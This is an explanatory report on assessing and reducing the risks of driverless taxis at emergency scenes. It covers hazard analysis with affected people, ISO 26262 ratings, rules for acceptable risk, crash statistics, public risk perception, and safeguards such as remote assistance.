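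The approach is less suited to events that last a few seconds, because a map of offices and complaint procedures does not show, for example, how far a taxi travels while its software classifies a hose. An appeal also comes too late to help a crew that loses water inside a burning house, whereas a city can still pay wrongly refused benefits, although this does not undo the hardship in the meantime. The city also knows who its benefit claimants are, while a pedestrian frightened by a taxi may not know which company to contact. To find hazards in the machine's movements, participants would need to watch a demonstration or walk through the scene with someone who can explain what the taxi would do at each moment.

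### A fairer comparison

None of these studies compared hazard lists made with and without affected people. For the robotic walking frame, Guiochet compared a method with a workshop but did not test the effect of adding patients.

A fair trial with MammoBot would use several pairs of teams, because one unusually talkative or experienced person could account for the difference between two teams. Both teams in a pair would have the same working hours and number of people, but one would include a patient with a spinal injury and the other an extra engineer or radiographer. The teams without patients would also need a diagram that patients had not helped to draw, so that they did not benefit from the comfort checks that the charity influenced. Judges who did not know which team had recorded each hazard would then decide whether it was real and how severe it was.

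Few companies would pay for such a trial, but a team can save a dated copy of its hazard list before it meets any participants. It can then mark who suggested each later addition, much as de Troya and colleagues did with colours. This would show whether the participants had raised anything new, though not what the team might have found with more time.

### What participants tend to add and miss

The evidence so far suggests that operators and affected people are most useful for hazards that depend on daily life, working conditions or relationships between people. On the street with the fire, they might add:

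| Kind of hazard | Who is likely to know about it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without injury | Passenger, family | A locked taxi frightens its passenger, or its cameras film people in distress |
| Local conditions | Residents | Parked cars leave a stopped taxi with nowhere to pull over |
| Pressure at work | Remote assistants | An assistant with forty requests waiting approves a route after a quick glance |
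| Use of power or data | Residents, civil society groups | The company keeps the footage and shares it with an insurer |
| No way to object | Firefighters, residents | The number on the taxi's door leads to a customer service line |

There is less evidence on what operators and affected people miss, because none of the studies set out to measure it. The SHARD tables in the MammoBot analysis give some indication, since they include arms that follow an out-of-date plan, angles in the wrong units and sensors whose calibration has drifted. A patient would feel the result of such a fault but would be unlikely to predict it. At Cambridge, participants often treated owning the robot as the same as owning its data. Axelsson and colleagues take this as a sign that people may not know how such robots share data with outside software. Someone who does not know this could overlook the firm that runs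 the software.

People also tend to describe their own situation. A passenger may ask for a door she can always open, without considering the cyclist about to pass it. Operators may leave out their own shortcuts, especially in front of a manager. The MammoBot list includes several actions that a radiographer might hesitate to admit, such as skipping a warning. Popular ideas about robots can also influence which hazards people name. One festival visitor listed "getting attacked by the robot", which Axelsson and colleagues suggest may come from the media.

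Identifying some hazards requires combining two people's knowledge. A firefighter knows that a burst hose coupling can spray water across the road. A perception engineer knows that a driverless taxi's software discards scattered lidar points because they usually come from rain. If the two discuss the system together, they may realise that the software could also discard points from a firefighter standing behind the spray.

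## Deciding which risks are acceptable, and to whom

A firefighter and a perception engineer may agree that the taxi's software could miss someone standing behind the spray from a burst hose, but still disagree about whether the taxi should be on the road. The team has to rate each hazard, choose a rule for what counts as safe enough, and decide whose judgement of the result matters.

### Rating a malfunction

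Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard caused by a malfunction on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, describes how hard it is for someone to prevent harm once the malfunction happens. Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and determines how rigorously the company must develop the parts involved. At S3 and C3, an exposure of E2 gives level B, E3 gives C and E4 gives D.

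The severity rating depends on how far the team traces the effects of a failure. Suppose a brake fault lets the taxi roll onto the hose at walking pace. A team that considers only the people in and around the car might rate this S0, while a team that also considers the two firefighters inside the house, who depend on the hose for water, would rate it S3.

Controllability is harder to apply to a car with no driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the standard's definition as avoiding harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes it more broadly, as the ability of the driver or others at risk to act. If only a driver's reactions count, nobody can control the hazard, so the taxi has to meet high integrity levels and engineers have to re-analyse parts designed for a lower one. Under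 the broader definition, the company could claim a better rating because firefighters can jump clear. The taxi's safety would then depend partly on the crew's agility, and a firefighter holding a hose with her back to the road may not see the taxi coming.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262*, written partly by engineers at the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, proposes two measures to fill the gap. Transferability is the car's ability to hand control to a backup and reach a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop, before a fault causes harm. Predictability is how well people nearby can anticipate what the car will do before they have to commit to a response.

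The proposal separates the transferability a system is designed to have from what tests show in a particular scene. The taxi's backup system might be designed to pull over to the kerb, but parked cars and a fire engine occupy the kerb on the street with the fire, so the taxi can only stop in its lane. The company would then have to qualify its claim, test further or restrict the operating domain. For predictability, the proposal lists pedestrians, cyclists, car drivers and truck drivers as examples of observers. A firefighter directing traffic would need a separate category, because she expects the taxi to obey her.

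### Whose exposure counts

ISO 26262 describes the exposure of a vehicle or its driver to a situation. Its guidance rates a situation that arises a few times a year as E2, and one that arises once a month or more as E3. The figures below are invented, and assume that one trip in 2,000 encounters an emergency scene, that 1,000 taxis each make 20 trips a day, and that the city has 40 fire crews, with one crew at each scene.

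| Whose exposure | Encounters | Class if the same wording applies | Level at S3 and C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One taxi | One every 100 days | E2 | B |
| One fire crew | One every four days | E3 | C |
| All the city's crews | Ten a day | None: the classes do not describe a whole city | None |

An engineer who uses the taxi's figure is following the standard. But if the fleet grows to 10,000 taxis, each taxi still encounters a scene every 100 days, while each crew now encounters a taxi two or three times a day. The rating stays the same even though the crews' risk has grown tenfold. The team could record exposure separately for each affected group, using the fire service's own count of incidents.

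The rating also doesn't address a misread hose, which is a functional insufficiency. A higher integrity level would require stronger protection against computer faults and coding errors, but neither causes this mistake. ISO 21448 does cover it, but has no equivalent of levels A to D. The developers set acceptance criteria and then gather evidence that the system meets them, so they first need a rule for what is acceptable.

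### Four rules for "safe enough"

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists several acceptance rules and treats "safe enough" as a matter of argument as well as numbers. Four of the rules used for driverless cars can lead to different decisions about the same taxi.

Under the **as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** rule, the company must keep reducing the risk until the next safeguard would cost grossly more than it is worth. The advantage of this rule is that a company cannot stop at a fixed target while cheap improvements remain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a live feed of fire addresses costs $400,000 a year and would prevent one loss every 20 years, or $8 million per loss prevented. The company will call this disproportionately expensive if it pictures the loss as a damaged house, but may not if it pictures two dead firefighters.

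In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive suggested that the highest tolerable risk of death is about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Firefighters are workers, but they accepted the dangers of fires, not those of a taxi company's software, so there is a good argument for applying the stricter public limit when that software puts them at risk.

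The rule that a new system must be **at least as good as the present one** comes from the railways and is known by its French abbreviation, GAMAB. It does not require anyone to put a price on a life, and it stops a new technology from making things worse overall. On the roads it sets a low bar, because tens of thousands of Americans die in crashes each year under the present system. Because it judges only the overall result, it also allows a gain in one place to offset a loss in another.

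One standard for acceptable risk is that autonomous vehicles cause less harm than human drivers, which engineers call a positive risk balance. The standard is appealing because a fleet that meets it prevents injuries. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that companies usually state it in terms of deaths, and recommends also considering injuries, local conditions and whether vulnerable road users face more risk. The comparison also depends on which human drivers the company chooses, because an average that includes drunk drivers is easier to beat than an average of sober drivers.

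The ISO standards and the draft UN template require the **absence of unreasonable risk**. Under this rule, a regulator can object to a particular behaviour, such as driving through fire scenes, even if the fleet's average safety is excellent. The difficulty is deciding who judges what is unreasonable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) examines an industry white paper that defines acceptable risk as risk that the developer accepts and that meets legal and social criteria. Koopman and Widen object that such definitions seem to give developers "an outsized vote".

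Laws combine these rules. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compared UN, EU, German and British law as it stood in early 2025. The UN and EU texts defined unreasonable risk as more risk than a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle would create. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 also used careful and competent drivers as its benchmark, which is stricter than using the average driver, because the average includes careless ones. The German rules contradicted each other. One passage allowed a level of risk typical of local traffic, another called for test evidence of greater safety than human driving, and a third required the authorities to withdraw a permit if danger to people "cannot be ruled out", a test no vehicle could pass.

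Nolte and colleagues argue for a wider definition of harm that includes damage to anything stakeholders value, such as mobility, and point out that the UK Act already mentions inconvenience to the public. The wider definition would make some trade-offs explicit. For example, a taxi that stops at every flashing light protects the fire crew but may leave a disabled passenger stranded, and a company that counts only injuries would have no reason to record the harm to the passenger.

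### Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers

Fatal accidents are so rare per mile that even a large fleet needs years to estimate their rate with much confidence. If they occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound on *r* after *n* miles without a fatal accident is the rate at which this chance equals 5%. At that rate, *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

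NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, most recently estimated a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, for the first half of 2026 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). A fleet would need to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of its taxis, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly above the national rate.

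Waymo does not report deaths separately, so the figure of zero is an assumption. The table shows how much one or two deaths would change the result.

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to get below 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 294 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 465 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 617 million |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. This matters for cases like one in Dallas in August 2026, after the period these miles cover, in which a man hit a Waymo and died. Police said another car hit him first, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

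Failing this test would not show that a fleet is dangerous. A fleet with exactly half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 294 million miles and have only a 22% chance of recording none, so it would probably fail.

Koopman used the same 3/*n* rule in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* and estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and its growth since has made the estimate out of date. His point that the calculation assumes software updates never introduce new defects still applies. Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software, and the older miles are weaker evidence about the current version.

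The national death rate is also an awkward benchmark. Besides drunk drivers, it includes old cars, as Koopman notes. It also includes freeways, whereas Waymo's comparisons cover surface streets. The units differ too. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. Comparing a single fleet's crash rate with a national rate per mile of traffic therefore makes the fleet look worse than it is.

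Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide much stronger evidence. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 55 fewer crashes. This implies about three crashes where 58 were expected, far too large a gap to be luck. Waymo chose the method, but it has published it in peer-reviewed journals and released the data for others to check.

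An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a smaller but still substantial benefit. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

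It is reasonable to conclude from these results that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people per mile than average drivers in the same cities. But Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, to match the way police count human crashes. If a taxi on the street with the fire blocks the second fire engine and the house burns down, the company's comparison does not include that harm.

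### How an average can hide a transfer of risk

A fleet can reduce the total number of injuries while increasing the risk for one group. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Serious injuries a year with human drivers | Serious injuries a year with driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 30 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 18 | 12 |
| Road workers and fire crews | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 48 |

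This fleet would pass a test that required fewer harms than human drivers cause, because it reduced total harms by 52%, even though injuries among road workers and fire crews tripled. The software could be struggling with hand signals and hoses, which it rarely encounters elsewhere. Assessors using ALARP might catch the problem if a cheap safeguard existed, and a regulator could call the risk to crews unreasonable, but neither would notice it from the total.

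Waymo's data show no sign of a transfer on this scale between broad groups. The company reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. But the pedestrian category includes commuters, children and road workers, and the taxis have had only seven pedestrian crashes, too few to compare smaller groups. As the fleet's safety record improves, there is less crash data to show who bears the remaining risk.

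Testing a system on particular groups can help show who faces more risk. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested eight pedestrian detectors from published research and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Companies do not necessarily use these detectors, and a car with lidar has other ways to detect a child, but the result is still a good reason to ask a taxi company for its own detection figures by age.

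An autonomous vehicle can transfer risk to other people without failing to detect anything. A driverless taxi that stops across a dropped kerb may force a wheelchair user into the road, where another car could hit her. Her injury would appear in that driver's record, so the taxi fleet's crash data might never show it. A disabled resident could point out this risk before launch.

### How lay people and experts judge risk

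Psychologists have long studied why the public and experts rank dangers differently. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr (1969) estimated from accident and spending data that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. Later researchers questioned the figure, partly because voluntary and involuntary risks also differ in other ways, such as how many people one accident can kill.

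*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes a study in which 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 college students and 15 professional risk assessors ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Both lay groups ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it 20th and motor vehicles first. The samples were small and unrepresentative, so the exact rankings matter less than the reasons for them.

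The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths a year. The lay groups could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgements of risk depended more on other qualities. Slovic grouped these into two factors. "Dread" covers lack of control, potential for catastrophe and an unfair division of risks and benefits. "Unknown" covers dangers that are new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. A driverless taxi is new, and the people in its path cannot control it or tell what it has detected, so the public will probably judge it more harshly than its crash record suggests.

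In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some people judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving ones. For the same share of people to accept them, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars. About half the respondents wanted a risk roughly a hundred times lower than that of present traffic.

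Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its taxis about 5.6 times as safe on that measure, while the 68% reduction that IIHS found makes them about three times as safe. Whether the fleet meets the respondents' lower threshold depends on which crashes are counted. Neither figure is conclusive, because the respondents' answers concerned deaths, for which the evidence is weakest.

Part of the demand for extra safety comes from overconfidence. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that Americans tended to think they drove more safely than others, and therefore wanted driverless cars to be much safer than the average driver. Many of them must be wrong about their own driving, but a sober, careful driver really is safer than average, and she would increase her risk by switching to a driverless taxi that was only as safe as the average driver.

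### Whether taking part changes what people accept

A survey records a person's first reaction. To find out whether engagement changes that reaction, researchers need to measure people's views before and after they have had time to ask questions and discuss the answers. The clearest example comes from genetically modified crops, another contested technology.

During a British government-sponsored debate on genetically modified (GM) crops and food, reported in *GM Nation?* (2003), organisers recruited 77 members of the public who had not taken part in the open meetings. The recruits met in small groups, looked into the subject in their own way for two weeks, and then met again. They became more willing to accept some possible benefits, such as medical ones, but more uneasy about the risks overall. Learning more did not reassure them, although companies often hope that information campaigns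 will reassure the public. The groups were small, though, and attitudes to GM food may not carry over to driverless taxis.

Encountering driverless cars may lead people to expect more safety benefits from them. *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles* (Penmetsa et al., 2019) analysed a survey of people in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing such cars. Pedestrians and cyclists who had encountered the cars expected greater safety benefits than those who had not. But the survey did not follow the same people over time, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to notice the cars. Uneventful encounters also reveal little about rare hazards, such as how a driverless car behaves at the scene of a fire.

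Neither study fairly tests engagement in the risk assessment of an autonomous system. The robot workshops collected hazards and requirements but did not measure how much risk participants would tolerate. Public decisions, such as California's 2023 permit decision, show what a regulator accepted, not whether the people who spoke had changed their minds. Engagement plausibly changes people's acceptance of risk, but whether it raises or lowers it is uncertain and probably depends on what they learn.

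A company could collect better evidence at little cost. Before a workshop, it could ask each firefighter how many blocked streets a year they would tolerate, and under what conditions. It could repeat the questions after the crew had seen test results and questioned the engineers, and ask a second crew that had received only a leaflet the same questions. It should let people answer "yes, if", because a scale from "unacceptable" to "acceptable" would not show that a firefighter who objects to the present taxi would accept one that her commander could move.

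### Whether the public misprices risk

Many safety specialists think the public holds driverless cars to the wrong standard. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the toll of human driving. In Smart Cities Dive, he says he wants decisions based on data from millions of miles, not "a single viral video".

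The U.S. Department of Transportation estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025 (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, 2026). If a city keeps out a safer fleet of driverless taxis because of one frightening incident, human drivers will injure people the taxis would not have, and no one will be able to identify those people. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which introducing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Waymo benefits from that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound as long as the cars really are safer.

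A single video of a driverless taxi running over a hose can be informative. A human driver's mistake is mostly their own, but every taxi with the same software may make the same one. One video isn't evidence that driverless taxis crash more often than people do, but it does give the public good reason to ask whether the company has fixed the fault across its fleet.

Some public objections to driverless taxis are about consent and fairness, and a lower crash rate does not address them. If a resident believes that driverless taxis hit more pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, Waymo can show her its data, which suggest that she is mistaken. But she may accept the figures and still object that the company earns the fares and its passengers choose the ride, while her street's fire crew carries a new risk that nobody asked it about.

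Consent also has limits as an argument against autonomous taxis. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with tired or drunk drivers, and banning the taxis would leave them exposed to those drivers without their consent. If every affected person had a veto, no transport system could operate, including the present one. It is fairer to attach conditions to the taxis' use than to ban them, particularly for groups whose risk rises even as total risk falls.

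A fire service might therefore accept that the fleet reduces injuries across the city and still refuse to allow it on narrow streets until a commander can get a taxi moved quickly. It could also require the company to report delays at fire scenes separately, so that a good citywide average doesn't hide them.

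## Choosing safeguards and checking what they do to others

A fire service may insist that its commander be able to get a taxi moved, but the company still has to choose how. The STPA constraint requires the taxi to move within N seconds of the commander's request, with confirmation that the request has arrived. Many safeguards could help meet this constraint, but some are more likely than others to work during a fire.

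### The order of preference

Safety engineers generally consider safeguards in this order:

1. Remove the hazard.
2. Restrict the operational design domain so that the system does not meet the hazard.
3. Build a safeguard into the machine.
4. Monitor for danger and stop.
5. Rely on people to step in.
6. Warn and train.

The order reflects how many things have to go right at the moment of danger. If taxis never enter a narrow street, nobody has to detect or decide anything there. A remote assistant can help only if the taxi sends a request, the connection holds, the assistant is free and the answer is correct. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four work only about 81% of the time. The lower levels also tend to give work to people outside the company, such as firefighters, who have little say over the design.

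The order is only a starting point. If a stronger safeguard takes two years to build, a company may need a weaker one to help fire crews in the meantime. It can also use several safeguards at once, as long as they would not all fail for the same reason.

| Level | Candidate for the taxi | What it needs | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Taxis use only roads where an engine can pass a stopped car | A map of road widths that allows for parked cars | Longer walks for passengers | Double parking narrows a "wide" road |
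| Restrict the domain | The fire service sends out a closed zone for each incident | A data link, and someone to send the message | Software on both sides, detours | The taxi enters before the message arrives, or cannot get out |
| Build in a safeguard | A firefighter can release the brakes and move the taxi | New hardware, and a way to keep thieves out | Redesign of the car | The crew cannot spare anyone |
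| Monitor and stop | The software detects flashing lights and stops | Reliable detection at night and in smoke | Delays from false alarms | The taxi stops in the lane the second engine needs |
| Rely on people | The commander calls an assistant, who directs the taxi | Staff with time and authority | Wages around the clock | The assistant is busy |
| Warn and train | Crews learn how to deal with the taxi | Time from every crew, for every model | Mostly the fire service's time | A new recruit meets an unfamiliar car |

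California now requires several of these. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can declare a closed zone, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it. Companies must also respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas plans to require licences and emergency response plans.

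Neither of California's time limits determines N. A company could answer the commander in 30 seconds and still take ten minutes to move the car. A taxi blocked by a fire engine parked behind it also cannot leave the zone when ordered to.

### The minimal risk condition in practice

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about the staff who assist their vehicles remotely. Several described a minimal risk condition, usually a stop, as the fallback. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if it received no answer. Motional, which develops robotaxis, wrote that if its staff cannot resolve a problem remotely, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it.

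Stopping and waiting may be the safest choice for an autonomous vehicle's passenger, but it can block a fire engine, so whether it minimises risk depends on whose risk the designers counted.

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) account of a public hearing. At least three hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a taxi by hand.

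In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the Stanford commentary on the power cut, Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. He says a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as "level 4", which means it needs no human to take over within its operating domain.

Such a minimum requirement could bar the taxi from waiting on a hose, beside a hydrant or in the only lane open to a fire engine. The software would need to rank stopping places, with the traffic lane last. It would also have to keep checking after the taxi stops, because a taxi that was in nobody's way can block a second fire engine when it arrives. Stopping before the turn into the street would usually be best, since the taxi still has room to leave.

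But the taxi sometimes should stop before it finds a better place. If a firefighter is crouching in front of it, it has to stop at once and clear the lane afterwards.

### Checking who bears the risk

A safeguard that protects one group can put another at risk. For each safeguard, the team can ask who bears the risk once it is in place and whether anyone consulted that group.

| Safeguard | Who benefits | Who may bear more risk | Whom to consult |
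|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi stops whenever it is unsure | Its passenger, people in front of it | A patient waiting for an ambulance, the family in the burning house | Fire and ambulance crews |
| Taxis avoid narrow streets | Fire crews, residents | Passengers who cannot walk far | Disabled passengers |
| A firefighter moves the taxi by hand | The family, the second crew | The firefighter, and colleagues who need her elsewhere | Fire crews |
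| The taxi asks for fewer confirmations | Drivers stuck behind it | Pedestrians, if the taxi decides wrongly | Pedestrians, road workers |
| Someone calls 911 about an unresponsive passenger | A passenger who is ill | Other people who need the same crew | Dispatchers, fire crews |

The fourth row resembles one of Waymo's responses to the power cut. Waymo announced that it would give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". This should reduce the queue for assistants, but if it does so by dropping confirmation checks, people crossing the road lose the protection of having a human check the car's decision. Waymo should be able to tell from its logs how often those checks caught a mistake.

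The problem in the last row affects emergency crews. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK. A sleeping passenger may really be ill, but each false alarm occupies a crew.

At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars. Smith writes that crews in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the industry.

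Moving risk from one group to another can be justified. A fire service might agree to move the occasional taxi by hand if the company pays for the extra time and the fleet prevents many injuries.

### The remote assistant as a safeguard

Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that remote assistants may be an important backup but could introduce new risks without proper oversight. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), found that all seven companies in the inquiry refused to disclose how often their assistants step in, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the vehicles depend on remote assistance.

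Adding remote assistants would not help when a car fails to detect its own mistake. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, its assistants do not continuously watch the cars and respond only when a car sends a request. Nothing would prompt a request from a taxi that has classified a hose as a speed bump with high confidence. An emergency line would help because the commander could start the conversation herself.

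**Workload.** Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars for each assistant, although not every car is on the road at once. This may be enough on a normal day, since most exchanges last seconds and the software usually resolves the problem before anyone answers. But if 1,500 cars needed help at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need about 11 minutes to clear the queue, even if no car sent a second request. Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make such delays much worse.

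Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. The hotline was slow when crews needed it most. City officials complained of slow responses, including one that took almost an hour. A company could reserve staff for the hotline so that requests from cars cannot delay a fire commander's call.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, monitors its assistants' workload and can make fewer taxis available when the assistants are too busy. Reducing the number of taxis is better than asking staff to work faster, but it does not move cars that are already stuck. Working conditions also vary by company. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

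Markey's report concentrates on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Average latency ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has established what latency is dangerous for remote advice. For the fire commander, a few hundred milliseconds matter far less than several minutes in a queue.

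Waymo says in its reply that a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Smith points out that if a power cut had also disabled wireless networks, the cars could not have received any help. A company should test its fallback with a whole district offline, because many disconnected cars would find it much harder than a single car to find free spaces at the kerb.

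Most of the companies let assistants give only advice, which the software can reject. Tesla also lets them drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Direct driving could free the second fire engine when the software finds no acceptable way out, but it makes latency more important and gives an intruder more to gain by breaking in.

An assistant's advice can also be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, about a Waymo car in Austin. The car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to an assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

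The companies had assured Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. But software can reject an answer only if it has another way to detect that the answer is wrong, and here it had requested help with that question. Markey criticises Waymo for employing assistants in the Philippines, but the assistant in this case was in Michigan.

Assistants can still be useful. The NTSB said that after a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car out of the traffic lane to the kerb.

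Motional trains its assistants for about 60 days, and Waymo recertifies its own every six months. Waymo's training includes simulations based on recordings of real events, which cannot prepare staff for a kind of emergency the fleet has never encountered. In their replies, the companies do not describe joint exercises with fire crews. Such exercises would make a commander and an assistant less likely to waste time working out which car is which.

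### Writing a requirement that someone can test

The constraint needs numbers and conditions before anyone can test it. One version might be:

*When a fire commander calls about a stopped taxi, an assistant must confirm the request within 30 seconds. Within 90 seconds of the call, either the taxi must be out of the lane or the assistant must have told the commander that it cannot move. This must hold at night, in smoke and with 500 other requests waiting.*

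The 30-second figure matches California's rule, but the other figures are invented, and the fire service should help set them. The commander also needs to know quickly if the taxi is stuck, so she can send the engine another way. A vaguer requirement, such as "the taxi must respond appropriately to emergency scenes", would let the company decide afterwards whether the taxi had passed.

The team also has to decide how many trials are enough. If the safeguard works in 59 independent trials without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time under those conditions. Showing a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 such trials.

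**Simulation** lets the team run many trials. They can vary the position of the hose and the parked cars, and have real assistants work through a simulated queue of 500 requests. But simulated firefighters behave the way the engineers expect firefighters to, so a real crew should review the scenes.

**Closed-course tests** use a real crew, engine and hose. The crew should work as it would at a fire, without following the company's script, and some of the firefighters should have no training on the taxi. The commander might find that she cannot use the door control in gloves, or that she cannot hear the assistant over the engine's pump.

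*First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025) describes a Texas project that could help with such tests. The project brought first responders and developers together at a summit in April 2024, where the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise demonstrated their vehicles. The researchers also compiled a catalogue of scenarios and best practices that a team could use to choose test scenes. Tests go further than demonstrations, which teach crews how a car normally behaves, because crews can try to make the car fail.

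**Staged deployment** gradually exposes the system to real streets. California requires testing with a safety driver and then without one before commercial service, with 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles. If one trip in 2,000 meets an emergency scene, as in the earlier invented example, and trips average five miles, each phase would include only about five such scenes, so the company also needs planned tests of them.

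Small fleets also cannot show what happens when a thousand cars need help at the same time. The company could set a condition for each expansion, such as load-testing the assistants' queue before adding cars. It could also keep its cars off narrow streets until fire crews have reviewed the cars' encounters with emergency scenes on wider streets.

### Signs of a weak safeguard

Some weaknesses are visible in a safeguard's wording. "The assistant will notice" and "the crew will keep clear" both rely on vigilance, but people miss rare events during long shifts, and firefighters are busy watching the fire. An alarm might help the assistant, but only if something in the car or the street can trigger it.

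Another warning sign is training that replaces redesign. After the power cut, Waymo promised updated training for first responders alongside its software changes. Training is a useful addition, but without the software changes, crews in every city would have to make up for the same fault.

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* called on companies in July 2026 to stop their cars from interfering with first responders and to present their solutions. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, described the inability to handle emergency scenes as a "functional insufficiency" and denied that such scenes were rare "edge cases" in his letter, quoted in Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). By that description, the fault lies in the design. Axios expects companies to need either better technology or more remote staff to move cars quickly. Better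 technology ranks higher in the order of preference, although extra staff could help sooner.

A company may also test a fix only on the case somebody reported. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might cut the power, block streets and bring down mobile networks at once, so better information about power cuts would solve only part of the problem.

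If a video shows the taxi driving over a flat yellow hose on a dry road, the team should also test full hoses, wet roads and other colours. A firefighter could suggest cases that the engineers have never seen, such as a hose that the crew has covered with a ramp so that traffic can cross. A taxi that stops for every hose would block the road there for no reason.

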